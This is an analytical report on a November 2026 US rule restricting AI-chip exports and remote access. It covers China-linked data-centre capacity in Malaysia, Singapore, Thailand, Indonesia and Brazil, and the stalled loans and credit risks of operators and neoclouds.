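This kind of subtraction can turn a small error into a large one. If, hypothetically, SemiAnalysis counted 10 million chips leaving factories and located 9.5 million, half a million would be missing. Overlooking chips equal to just 3% of those it located, or 285,000, would explain more than half of that gap. Some of the overlooked chips would be in warehouses or waiting for a data centre to get its power connection. SemiAnalysis may know the market well enough to keep its errors smaller, but outsiders can't check this without its model.

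SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of the chips, which would make its figure from Asian trade too low. But the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which inflate the figure. The public evidence therefore does not support SemiAnalysis in calling its figure a minimum ("at least") or the trade statistics "infallible". The firm also has a commercial reason to present its data as showing something that official counts miss.

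Neither method measures the effect of the rule, because the trade took place before it. Taiwan usually publishes its first export figures within about ten days of the end of a month, so the figures for November were due shortly after 5 December. They will cover 18 days before the rule took effect. The figures for December, the first full month with the rule in force, will arrive in January.

A fall in Taiwan's server exports to Malaysia in those figures would support the reports of a halt. If exports to the United States and Japan rose by a similar amount, Nvidia and the server makers probably found other buyers, leaving the operators in Johor with most of the loss. Analysts will have to allow for the customers Nvidia excluded before July, because losing their orders would have reduced shipments to the region even if BIS had done nothing.

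## How much data-centre capacity depends on Chinese tenants

There are no public figures on how much of Southeast Asia's data-centre capacity serves Chinese companies, so estimates of what the November rule puts at risk rely on incomplete lists of owners and tenants. The fullest is economist Alicia Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (24 November 2026), which estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, with an upper bound of 63%. Both figures are measures of exposure, not forecasts of how much capacity will close or stand empty.

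### What the range of 32% to 63% measures

The lower figure counts the owners and tenants that Garcia Herrero could identify as Chinese or tied to China. The upper figure adds all capacity whose tenants are unknown, as if every one of them were Chinese. The 31 points between the two are therefore the unknown part, and the remaining 37% has no known link to China. If unknown tenants were Chinese as often as known ones, the share would be:

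- 32 ÷ (32 + 37) = about 46%

This is only a rough way to fill the gap. Microsoft usually announces its data centres, but a Chinese company that rents through a reseller has more reason to stay anonymous, so Chinese tenants could make up a larger share of the unknown capacity than of the known capacity.

So many tenants are unknown because about 84% of the region's capacity is colocation, in which an operator owns the building and rents space to others under private contracts. When a company such as Google builds a data centre for itself, the owner is also the user, so anyone can look up who uses it. Only 16% of the region's capacity was built this way, compared with 48% in the United States.

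The estimate also mixes ownership with tenancy. Garcia Herrero names Bridge and DayOne as the two biggest China-linked operators, with 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, but says their main tie to China is their customer ByteDance. The remote-access licence requirement depends on who the tenants are, so a Chinese-owned centre with only Japanese tenants would not trigger it. The older controls would still restrict the owner's own chip purchases.

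These estimates measure capacity as electrical power for every kind of machine, but the rule covers only advanced AI chips, so even 32% could overstate the exposure. For example, if a Chinese company rents 100 megawatts (MW) in Johor and uses 40 for AI chips and the rest for ordinary web servers, the estimates count all 100 as China-linked, but the rule affects at most 40. Some of those 40 may qualify for the exemption for recommender systems.

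The threshold exempts very little capacity. One of Nvidia's GB300 racks draws roughly 0.13 MW, so the limit of 2.8 racks comes to about 0.4 MW, a tiny fraction of the power a modern data centre uses. Garcia Herrero reasonably concludes that the rule covers almost any AI data centre with Chinese customers.

Some older evidence suggests a high share. In April 2025, Joe Gao, a board member of an investment firm that specialises in Chinese AI businesses, called Chinese companies the "primary clients" of data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). But Gao gave no percentage, and American companies have expanded in Malaysia since then.

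China also relies on Southeast Asia for computing power, though less than the region's data centres rely on Chinese tenants. Garcia Herrero cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, and other data that put two-thirds of overseas rental demand in Southeast Asia. Together, these figures imply that the region supplies about 15% of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

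### The claim that half of future capacity may not happen

A second widely repeated figure comes from *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a Straits Times report from Johor. It quotes an unnamed source in Shanghai, who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project, as saying that up to half of the signed future data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. The newspaper reported this as one person's gloomy view and did not make its own estimate.

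He said operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity before they had customers, to lock in the price, and may have reserved half of it for Chinese clients. They were willing to do this because the profit from renting out the capacity could exceed the penalty for unused power.

To get from there to a loss of half, one has to assume that Chinese clients give up everything reserved for them and that nobody else takes it:

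- lost share = share reserved for Chinese clients × part they give up × part nobody else takes
- his upper limit: 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 50%

If licences and exemptions let Chinese clients keep a third of the half they now use, and other tenants took half of what they gave up, the loss would be about 17% of the total (0.5 × 2/3 × 1/2). These fractions are invented for illustration, and there is no evidence yet for better ones.

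Operators who reserved power on speculation would probably have left some of it unused anyway, so a lapsed reservation in 2028 would be weak evidence that the rule caused damage. Other people in the industry told Mustaffa that the exposure is uneven, because Malaysian data centres also run social media and online shopping. The source's figure of half and Garcia Herrero's 32% to 63% don't confirm each other, because one concerns reserved electricity and the other concerns machines already running.

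### Malaysia

Malaysia has the most to lose. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of its data-centre capacity is linked to China. ByteDance, Tencent and the Chinese data-centre operator GDS are among the companies in Johor, the state next to Singapore, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*. Speedmatrix, an affiliate of Megaspeed, reportedly ran chips there for Alibaba.

Published figures for the size of Malaysia's data-centre industry differ by a factor of more than forty, mainly because they count projects at different stages. The technology association PIKOM counted the capacity running in 2024. *Malaysia on track to become one of Asia-Pacific’s largest data centre markets* (The Star, 2025) reports a later figure from the property company JLL, and *Johor & Kuala Lumpur to emerge as Southeast Asia’s biggest data center* (w.media, 2025) covers a JLL study that counted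 planned capacity. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (Tan, 2026) reports a count by the Malaysian investment bank Kenanga of projects that have secured electricity. The largest figure is the trade minister's total for all approved projects.

| What the figure counts | Date | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Running data centres (PIKOM) | 2024 | 505 |
| Running data centres (JLL) | November 2025 | about 835 |
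| Planned in Johor and Kuala Lumpur (JLL) | mid-2025 | 3,530 |
| Pipeline with electricity secured (Kenanga) | November 2026 | 12,300 |
| Maximum demand of 117 approved projects (trade minister) | November 2026 | about 23,500 |

Tan reported that only 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating in November 2026, so the capacity a percentage represents depends on which projects are counted. A 45% share is about 375 MW of JLL's figure for running centres, but over 10,000 MW of the capacity of all approved projects. Garcia Herrero's estimate is for live capacity, so the smaller number is closer to what she measured, though Malaysia has certainly added capacity since JLL's count.

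Much of the pipeline was unlikely to be running soon, even without the rule. The research firm BMI expected Johor's new data centres to need about 30 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). That is an average of roughly 3,400 MW. Other states will add to that demand, and data centres rarely run at their maximum, but the forecast still implies that a large part of the 12,300 MW will be unbuilt or idle in 2031.

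Investment approvals should be read with the same caution, because they cover what companies plan to spend, often over several years and much of it on imported servers. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (nearly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment over 86 projects in the first nine months of 2026, Mustaffa reported. This was 35.2% of all approved investment in the country. Contract awards for building data centres, which are closer to actual activity, came to a record RM18.2 billion in 2026, according to Tan.

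If a company drops an approved project before construction, Malaysia loses expected jobs and spending but no existing capacity. Abandoning a half-finished building is worse because money has already been spent on land and construction. If a Chinese tenant leaves a centre that is already running, the building and its power connection remain, but the operator loses rent it may need to repay its loan.

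Approvals had also slowed before BIS acted. BusinessToday's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026) gives RM95.8 billion for data centres and cloud computing in the first half of the year. Comparing this with the nine-month total gives:

- average quarter in the first half: 95.8 ÷ 2 = RM47.9 billion
- third quarter: 123.5 − 95.8 = RM27.7 billion

That is a fall of about 42%. One or two very large projects can move a quarter's total, but the fall fits S&P Global Ratings' description of the sector in July as in "reset mode" after rapid expansion. S&P still thought capacity could nearly triple by 2030, according to Xinhua's *S&P expects Malaysia to triple data center capacity by 2030* (2026). Malaysia had also tightened its own requirements, and new operators must now show they have their own power and water. If approvals are low again in the fourth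 quarter, the US rule will be only one of several possible reasons.

Few reports name particular projects in trouble. ByteDance's planned leases from Aolani are in doubt, and many operators are waiting for halted server deliveries. In October, Megaspeed was building a large data centre in Kota Tinggi, Johor. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, which is separate from the November rule and much harsher for those companies.

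The Malaysian government has chosen to cooperate with Washington. On 12 November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). After BIS announced the rule, he said operators should comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government then advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Malaysia has good reason to avoid a dispute with the United States, which was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of the year. US investment across all industries was about RM60 billion, compared with RM38 billion from China.

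### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Garcia Herrero does not publish separate percentages for Singapore and Indonesia, but her other figures limit what they can be. If Malaysia and Thailand hold half of the four countries' live capacity, and more than 45% of that half is China-linked, then the China-linked share in Singapore and Indonesia combined must be less than 19% for the overall share to be 32%. The half is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the 45% belongs to her lower estimate.

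Singapore is an older market with little room to grow. Its government stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019, which helped send the boom across the border to Johor. In 2024 the government put the country's capacity at more than 1,400 MW. Stan (2026), in *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*, reports a regional pipeline of 6,000 MW from the research firm Arizton and says planned capacity is four times operating capacity. That implies only about 1,500 MW operating in all of Southeast Asia, which looks doubtful because Singapore and Malaysia alone exceed it. Arizton presumably uses a narrower definition, and its pipeline for the whole region is half of Kenanga's for Malaysia.

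Singapore is also exposed outside its own data centres, because companies based there, such as Aolani and Megaspeed, put their chips in Malaysia. The government said it was talking to affected companies and to Washington, and exploring how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The government seems to want easier licensing for local businesses.

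Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, was slower to draw conclusions. "It's still an interim rule," she said (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

Thailand receives much less attention than Malaysia, although Garcia Herrero puts its China-linked share above 45% too. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) repeats the range of 32% to 63%, which is for the region, not for Thailand. The same site reported in a headline that Thailand ran a record current-account deficit for October as data-centre imports surged. Large amounts of equipment were therefore arriving just before the rule, and operators may have enough to keep building for some months. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was "prepared"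 and would examine data centres more closely because it did not want to be a transit point for chips going to China.

In Indonesia, much of the interest is in Batam, an island near Singapore that investors group with Johor as one market. Ang reported that the government said it was reviewing the rule and asking the industry how it might affect operations and investment. Moonshot's cancelled $150 million order for an Indonesian data centre is the clearest example of lost business, though Indonesia's known exposure is probably smaller than Malaysia's.

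Planned or installed capacity can overstate a site's actual computing power. When officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026, they found unused server racks without the AI chips that should have been in them.

### Brazil

BIS cited the risk of diversion as its reason for choosing all five countries, but it did not explain what was risky about Brazil, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026). The article suggests the most likely explanation is a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, where ByteDance is the customer. TikTok pledged in December 2025 to invest more than 200 billion reais there, but the site was still under construction in November 2026.

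The explanation is plausible but does not fit the rule perfectly. The remote-access licence requirement would already cover ByteDance's use of chips in Ceará, as it does everywhere else, if that were BIS's only concern. Adding Brazil to the five-country list also affects buyers with no Chinese customers. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) names two groups that could be affected: the federal government, which wants to buy a supercomputer, and private companies building data centres under Redata, a Brazilian incentive scheme.

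The list may affect ByteDance's project despite the exemption for recommender systems, which does not appear to extend to the five-country requirement. A non-American operator at Pecém would therefore have to ask BIS before importing chips, even if the chips only ranked TikTok videos.

Souza's *Data center no Brasil* describes Brazil's hopes of selling computing power to customers abroad. These plans are now harder to finance because a foreign agency can delay the main piece of equipment. Brazil has so far built far less than Malaysia, so most of what it could lose is future investment. The Brazilian government appears not to have responded publicly in any detail by early December.

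### Whether American companies could take the space

The region would lose much less if Microsoft or Google rented the capacity that Chinese companies give up. American companies are the obvious replacements because they can bring chips into the five countries without the five-country licence. Kenanga's analysts expect demand in Malaysia to stay strong but to shift towards American customers and operators with no links to China, Tan reported. They also expect little harm to builders, because most of the builders they follow work for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. RHB, another Malaysian investment bank, also expects the effect on builders to be manageable.

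The exclusion depends on who receives the chips. Suppose ByteDance leaves a hall in Johor. If Microsoft leases the hall and installs its own servers, it is the recipient and needs no licence. But if Microsoft rents computing time from a Malaysian neocloud that buys the servers, the neocloud is the recipient and needs a licence. American companies can therefore replace Chinese tenants in a building more easily than they can replace a neocloud's Chinese customers. This favours colocation operators, which provide space and power for tenants' own servers.

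American ownership may also help, because an operator whose ultimate parent is in the United States should qualify for the exclusion. US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators, according to Garcia Herrero. All four owners are considering a sale. An operator sold to a buyer from Singapore or the Middle East would lose that advantage, so such a buyer would probably pay less than an American one.

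The best reason for an American company to want a vacated site is its working grid connection, which lets a tenant start years earlier than at a new site. BMI thought grid connections could limit growth in Malaysia more than electricity supply, since local substations and transmission lines are short of capacity. Tenaga Nasional, the national power company, plans to spend RM43 billion on the grid, but major projects usually take five to ten years.

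The design may be less suitable. Nvidia's newest racks need liquid cooling and very dense wiring. A hall that a Chinese AI developer used for training should suit an American company doing the same work, but one built for ordinary servers would need expensive changes. Hyperscalers also tend to have their own standards for layout, security and backup power, which is partly why they build so many of their own data centres.

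Contracts could take longest to sort out. An operator cannot offer the space to Google while ByteDance holds the lease. ByteDance might keep paying in the hope of a licence, use the space for exempt work, or argue that the rule has ended its obligations. The leases are private, so it is hard to say which of these they allow. An operator with an empty hall and loan payments due may also have to accept a lower rent from the next tenant.

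Kenanga estimated that about 36% of US hyperscalers' overseas capacity could move to the United States, and that this would affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Those figures imply that US hyperscalers account for about 28% of the pipeline (10 ÷ 0.36). If Chinese tenants accounted for 45% of the pipeline, as they do for live capacity, US hyperscalers would need about two and a half times their planned capacity to replace them all.

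Some of that growth would not be new. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google were already leading the next wave of AI capacity in Malaysia in September. In July, Kenanga found that hyperscalers were starting large campuses in Negeri Sembilan and Selangor, according to w.media's *Malaysia enters second wave of data center boom* (2026). If Google moves into a vacated hall in Johor and builds one fewer in Selangor, the Johor operator recovers its rent, but Malaysia ends up with less capacity than expected.

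The US government may also discourage the companies it has just exempted. On 20 November, one day after the rule took effect, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no rate or date and said he had not yet told his own officials. He spoke about building, so it is unclear whether he would also tax companies that lease existing halls.

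Kenanga's 10% estimates how much Malaysia might lose under this plan. The bank does not expect American companies to withdraw completely, because some services have to run close to their users, some countries restrict where data can go, and power is short in the United States too. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that many American communities have also turned against data centres, which gives companies a reason to keep looking abroad. Kenanga expects the effect of US policy to become clearer in 2027. Operators with large Chinese tenants need their licences by 17 February, so they may have to look for American replacements before those companies know how much the tax would cost them.

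## What lenders and credit-rating agencies concluded

A data-centre operator that loses its Chinese tenants has to keep paying its lenders while it looks for new tenants. In late November Fitch Ratings, one of the three big credit-rating agencies, said the November rule would slow data-centre investment in Asia-Pacific and make it more selective. It expected the most pressure on neoclouds that depend on Chinese customers and advanced US chips, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *美國收緊晶片管制 惠譽:拖累亞洲數據中心投資* (2026).

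Fitch did not think the controls would reduce overall demand for computing power. According to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026), Fitch had argued in August that infrastructure, rather than demand, would increasingly shape growth in Singapore and Johor. The rule adds another limit, because an operator with land, electricity and customers can now still lack permission to import its chips.

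### What a neocloud can do without its Chinese customers

A neocloud's cash flow depends on renting out nearly all its chips to customers who are legally allowed to use them. Fitch described several ways a neocloud could keep operating if it can no longer serve its Chinese customers, and warned that each could reduce revenue.

The neocloud could resell the capacity to other customers at a discount. The discount may be small while chips are scarce, but it would grow if many operators in Johor lost their tenants in February and offered the same chips at once.

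The operator could also sell slower computing services, but this does not avoid the rule by itself, because many slow chips together can still exceed the threshold. To serve Chinese customers without a licence, the operator has to stay below the threshold or use chips the controls do not cover, and either option leaves it with less computing power to sell.

The borrower could instead keep its existing Nvidia chips and give up newer ones. This matches the rule's penalty, which threatens future chip deliveries. Rents for old chips usually fall as better ones arrive, but the borrower's loan payments stay the same.

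### How lower use leads to missed payments

Lenders compare a borrower's cash with what it owes:

- debt cover = (revenue − fixed costs) ÷ debt payments

A hypothetical neocloud would earn $100 million a year if all its chips were rented. It has fixed costs of $30 million and debt payments of $45 million.

| Capacity rented | Revenue | Cash after fixed costs | Debt cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90 million | $60 million | 1.33 |
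| 75% | $75 million | $45 million | 1.00 |
| 60% | $60 million | $30 million | 0.67 |

When use drops by a third, from 90% to 60%, the cash available for lenders halves because fixed costs do not shrink. If Chinese customers rented half of the 90% and all left, the company would have to replace two-thirds of that business to break even. Cutting prices can do similar damage. If the company rents out 90% of its chips at a 20% discount, revenue is $72 million and debt cover is 0.93.

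At 60% use, the company is short by $15 million a year. If it had set aside six months of debt payments, or $22.5 million, that reserve would cover the shortfall for eighteen months. A default caused by tenants leaving in February 2027 might not happen until the middle of 2028. Lenders would probably step in earlier, because loan contracts often require debt cover well above 1. With a minimum of 1.2, this borrower would be in breach once use fell below 84%.

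### Why chips and tenants arrive late

In Asia-Pacific, banks lend mainly to individual data-centre projects, at 60% to 70% of the project's value, according to the research firm CreditSights, cited by TechNode Global. They usually want customers committed for at least seven to ten years. The developer of an ordinary data centre can often meet this condition early. Fitch's 2026 outlook described tenants committing to space at the design stage, which gives the construction lender some protection, according to UzDaily's *Fitch: Global Data Center and IT Sector Remains Resilient in 2026*.

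Fitch noted that operators usually buy chips and get customers' final commitments late in a development. An operator that borrows $400 million at 9% to buy chips early pays $3 million a month in interest while the chips sit unused and age. Customers also prefer to choose among the latest chips when the site is nearly ready.

The rule therefore affects these projects after most of the construction money has been spent. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may now ask for the US licence before they release money for chips (AsiaOne, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, 2026). But BIS will want to know who will use the chips, and a customer may not commit until it has a delivery date, which the operator can't give without the loan.

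An operator that opens a data centre late can also lose its tenant. 董 (2026) reported in *警告“下调评级”数据中心* that S&P Global Ratings warned in October about delayed data centres in the United States, whose tenants may be entitled to lower rent or even to end the contract. In Asia, according to Purush, an operator that loses a major customer may still owe money for reserved power, construction work and interest.

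### The loans that stalled

By 17 November, within two days of BIS filing the rule, several bankers reviewing deals with Chinese customers had put them on hold or decided not to take part, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026). Aolani, the neocloud that serves ByteDance in Malaysia, had just begun inviting banks to join a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips. Bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out or not joining, and work on the loan stopped, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). Aolani said it was working with regulators and its lenders to comply.

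The table also draws on The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders reportedly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | up to $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Delayed sharing out the loan; sought stricter terms |
| Zankore, Indonesia | up to $3.1 billion | None named | Asked whether the chips could lawfully be shipped and used |
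| PaleBlueDot, for South Korea | about $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Asked whether the site needed a licence |
| Aolani, for Malaysia | $480 million | ByteDance | Froze work on the loan |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined |
| GMI Cloud, for Thailand | $300 million | Tencent, expected | A private credit fund stepped back |

Faisal (2026) writes in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that Bloomberg put four of these loans at $7.8 billion on 25 November and reported no cancellations. The total matches the sum for Bridge, Aolani, Digital Halo and GMI Cloud, and Bridge accounts for about 85% of it. Bridge had already borrowed $2.8 billion for a Malaysian site in 2025. If part of Bridge's larger loan would replace older debt, less than $7.8 billion of new lending is at risk.

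PaleBlueDot's case shows how hard the rule is for a lender to apply. The company is based in California, and South Korea is not one of the five countries, so only the remote-access requirement is in question. The exemption for recommender systems might cover Xiaohongshu, which runs a social network, but lenders would have to trust that it used the chips for nothing else.

Some of the caution came before the rule. The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026) reports that at least nine bankers had privately worried about such deals by January, and that a Western bank had turned down a Malaysian operator in late 2025 because of a link to China. By January, PaleBlueDot was already struggling to borrow about $300 million for a site in Tokyo, also for Xiaohongshu. In July, S&P had reported a $20 billion funding gap in Malaysia's data-centre sector, according to AECVCCI's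 *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite* (2026).

Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase added a clause to Bridge's loan that makes Bridge responsible for obeying US export controls and could let the banks declare a default if it does not. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that they made the change before news broke of Jensen Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's founder, and therefore before BIS filed the rule. The banks may well have expected a similar rule.

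About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said on 18 November that their firms had not changed their terms, and that American banks had more to fear. But by 25 November Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's major banks were reviewing their data-centre clients, Faisal reported. Singapore loan bankers predicted that loans for chips in Southeast Asia could slow for six to twelve months. S&P thought lenders would stay cautious even if Washington withdrew the rule.

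### Zankore and Nvidia's promise

Zankore's loan tests whether Nvidia's support is enough to reassure lenders. Nvidia is developing the company with the Indonesian telecoms operator Indosat and the Finnish equipment maker Nokia. Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026) reports that Nvidia had agreed to buy up to 100 MW of any unsold computing capacity for six years, but that the parties had not settled the terms.

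If a rack of 72 chips costs about $4 million and draws 0.13 MW, $3.1 billion would buy roughly 775 racks, which would need about 100 MW. On those rough figures, Nvidia's promise would cover nearly everything the loan could pay for.

Five banks underwrote the $3.1 billion loan, committing to provide all the money and planning to sell parts of it to other lenders. This sale, called syndication, missed its end-of-October target, according to *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026). The November rule cannot explain the missed date, but it has since given buyers another reason to refuse. If the five banks had equal shares and sold nothing, each would be committed to lend about $620 million.

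Zankore had not drawn any of the money by early December, so the banks have committed to lend but have lost nothing. Two people told Reuters that lenders may lean towards cancelling a signed loan like this if the borrower fails to get a licence. Nvidia's promise to buy computing capacity that Zankore can't sell may be of little help in that case, because without a licence Zankore would have no chips and so no capacity.

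### How much the banks could lose

Garcia Herrero, chief economist for Asia-Pacific at the French bank Natixis, counts $48 billion in syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. Banks from the region provided 31% (about $15 billion), European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Reuters attributes the same total to a Natixis report, so the two accounts are a single estimate. Natixis is one of Zankore's underwriters, so it has a stake in the market it describes.

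Chinese and Southeast Asian banks lent only $3.6 billion of the total to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from China-linked sources. Garcia Herrero attributes the small figure to scarce data. The 80% threshold also excludes a project that gets half its revenue from ByteDance, even though losing that revenue could easily leave it unable to pay its debts. If lending were proportional to capacity, her estimate that 32% of the region's capacity is China-linked would correspond to about $15 billion. Neither number is a forecast of losses, since many of these borrowers may get licences or find other tenants.

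Chinese banks have lent much more to ByteDance itself. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan reportedly meant for data centres in Southeast Asia. Repayment depends on ByteDance's whole business. Lenders treated revenue from TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin as their security, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. A bank that financed a single data-centre hall in Johor can't rely on that revenue unless ByteDance's lease obliges the company to keep paying.

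Banks have also found it harder to reduce their exposure. Singapore's DBS was working on a deal to pay outside investors to absorb some of the losses on about $1 billion of lending if borrowers default, but progress slowed after the rule, according to 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026).

### DayOne and the operators in Johor

S&P told reporters on 25 November that Johor's data centres had significant exposure and that some operators might have to find new customers. It expected their debts to become harder to service as rents came under pressure, customers left and capital spending rose, according to *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽*, an article by 文 (2026) for the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

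Neither Fitch nor S&P appears to have downgraded a named Southeast Asian operator because of the rule by 5 December. Moody's does not appear to have published a view on these borrowers. The lack of downgrades is only mildly reassuring, because many data-centre loans have no public rating.

DayOne has published more about its finances than most operators because it applied for a US listing. It owed $4.43 billion at the end of June, and about 69% of its revenue came from one customer, which The Information identified as ByteDance (郑, 2026, *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*). In the first half of 2026, it spent $3.11 billion on land, equipment and construction, while its operations brought in only $14 million of cash. DayOne therefore needs new money to keep expanding, even if every tenant pays on time.

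DayOne planned to raise up to $5 billion by selling shares, but put the sale on hold in November. Now Finance's *新加坡數據中心運營商DayOne傳暫緩美國IPO計劃* reports that Bloomberg's sources blamed investors' doubts about the value of AI infrastructure and said DayOne might try again in 2027. DayOne had been considering a smaller or later sale since October, when two other data-centre companies, Firmus and AirTrunk, shelved or postponed their own listings. The rule may have made market conditions worse, but the problems began before it.

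DayOne also told its lenders that it was ending contracts with Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, which rented 18 MW, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). The decision followed from the US blacklist, not the November rule. The loss is small for a company with 962 MW in service.

### Why losses may stay limited

DayOne's contracts are a good reason not to expect a wave of defaults. Most last 10 to 15 years and require tenants to pay whether or not they use the space, according to *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026). The contracts may still let a tenant leave if the law changes. ByteDance had reserved 838 MW in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and shopping businesses, and some of that use may qualify for the recommender exemption.

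Operators that do lose tenants will be looking for new ones in a market with little empty space. Only 0.7% of Johor's colocation space was vacant, according to Cushman & Wakefield, a property company, whose figures Caixin reported. That is about 12 MW of the 1,654 MW that S&P's research arm counts in data centres with several tenants. But Chinese companies helped to fill that space, so the low vacancy rate is weak evidence of how quickly operators could fill it without them.

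Borrowers in Asia-Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to the data company Dealogic. This total also mostly covers the time before the rule, which took effect only two weeks before the period ended. Bankers told Reuters that they were being more careful but were not pulling out, and Mustaffa quotes a Johor property consultant who also thought capital had become "more selective" but had not left.

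Lenders would probably recover more from buildings than from chips if a borrower defaulted. If a bank lends 65% of the value of a $200 million data centre, the building can lose $70 million in value before it is worth less than the loan. Its grid connection is also useful to almost any new tenant. Chips lose value faster, and in Malaysia a lender that seizes them may need a US licence to sell them to a local buyer. However, 中财网 reported that a group including the investment firm Blackstone may lower its offer for a set of Asia-Pacific data centres. Lower sale prices would leave other lenders with less protection.

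Some borrowers also need to refinance soon. In September 2025 the Chinese operator Zdata was seeking a loan of about $500 million, for perhaps two or three years, to fund a project in Johor, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Data Center Firm Zdata Seeks $500 Million Private Loan* (2025). Zdata's clients included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Such a loan would fall due around 2027 or 2028, and Zdata would need a lender willing to refinance it even if all its tenants were still paying.

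Wealthy owners such as Bain Capital, which owns Bridge, and Partners Group, which backs Digital Halo, could put in more money to protect their investments. But a loan to a single project usually gives the bank a claim on that project alone, so the owner can abandon the project without repaying the loan unless it has signed a guarantee. Nvidia has offered some customers guarantees and promised to support the resale value of their chips. That support depends on Nvidia's own finances, and Caixin reported in a headline on 26 November that the company's credit rating faced a downgrade.

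## S&P Global's warning and the wider Asian chip supply chain

On 21 November, two days after the November rule took effect, S&P Global published a broader warning about US technology controls in its monthly *Geopolitical Risk Brief* (2026). The brief comes from S&P Global Market Intelligence, which sells economic forecasts and country-risk analysis. S&P Global Ratings, which assessed Johor's data centres, is a separately managed division, according to the brief's May edition. The brief is therefore a political forecast and does not assess any borrower's credit.

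Free Press Journal's *US-China AI Chip Battle May Intensify* (25 November) reports that S&P thought the United States could add restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China over the next six months, until late May 2027. S&P cited growing support in both parties for tighter controls, after allegations that Chinese companies had got around the existing ones. The article does not give the S&P report's title, but it covers the same themes as the brief, so the report and the brief are very probably the same document.

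### Which restrictions already existed

The newspaper describes every measure as a future possibility, although BIS had already adopted some of them. S&P may have written much of the text before BIS filed the rule on 16 November, since it quotes an average oil price for the first half of that month. The table separates the measures in force from further steps, which are in the last column. These steps are examples of what each part of the forecast could mean in practice, not S&P's own predictions.

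| Area of the forecast | In force since 19 November | Possible next step, not adopted by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese use of foreign clouds | Remote-access licence above the threshold | Controls on the rental itself |
| Diversion through third countries | Five-country licence | More countries on the list |
| Checks on users in Malaysia and Singapore | Operators must investigate customers' ownership | Outside inspections |
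| Chip monitoring | Reports on exempt shipments to American-owned recipients | Location checks built into chips |
| Direct sales to China | No new limit | An end to H200 approvals |
| Suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Stricter tests for foundries and packaging companies | New limits on chipmaking equipment |

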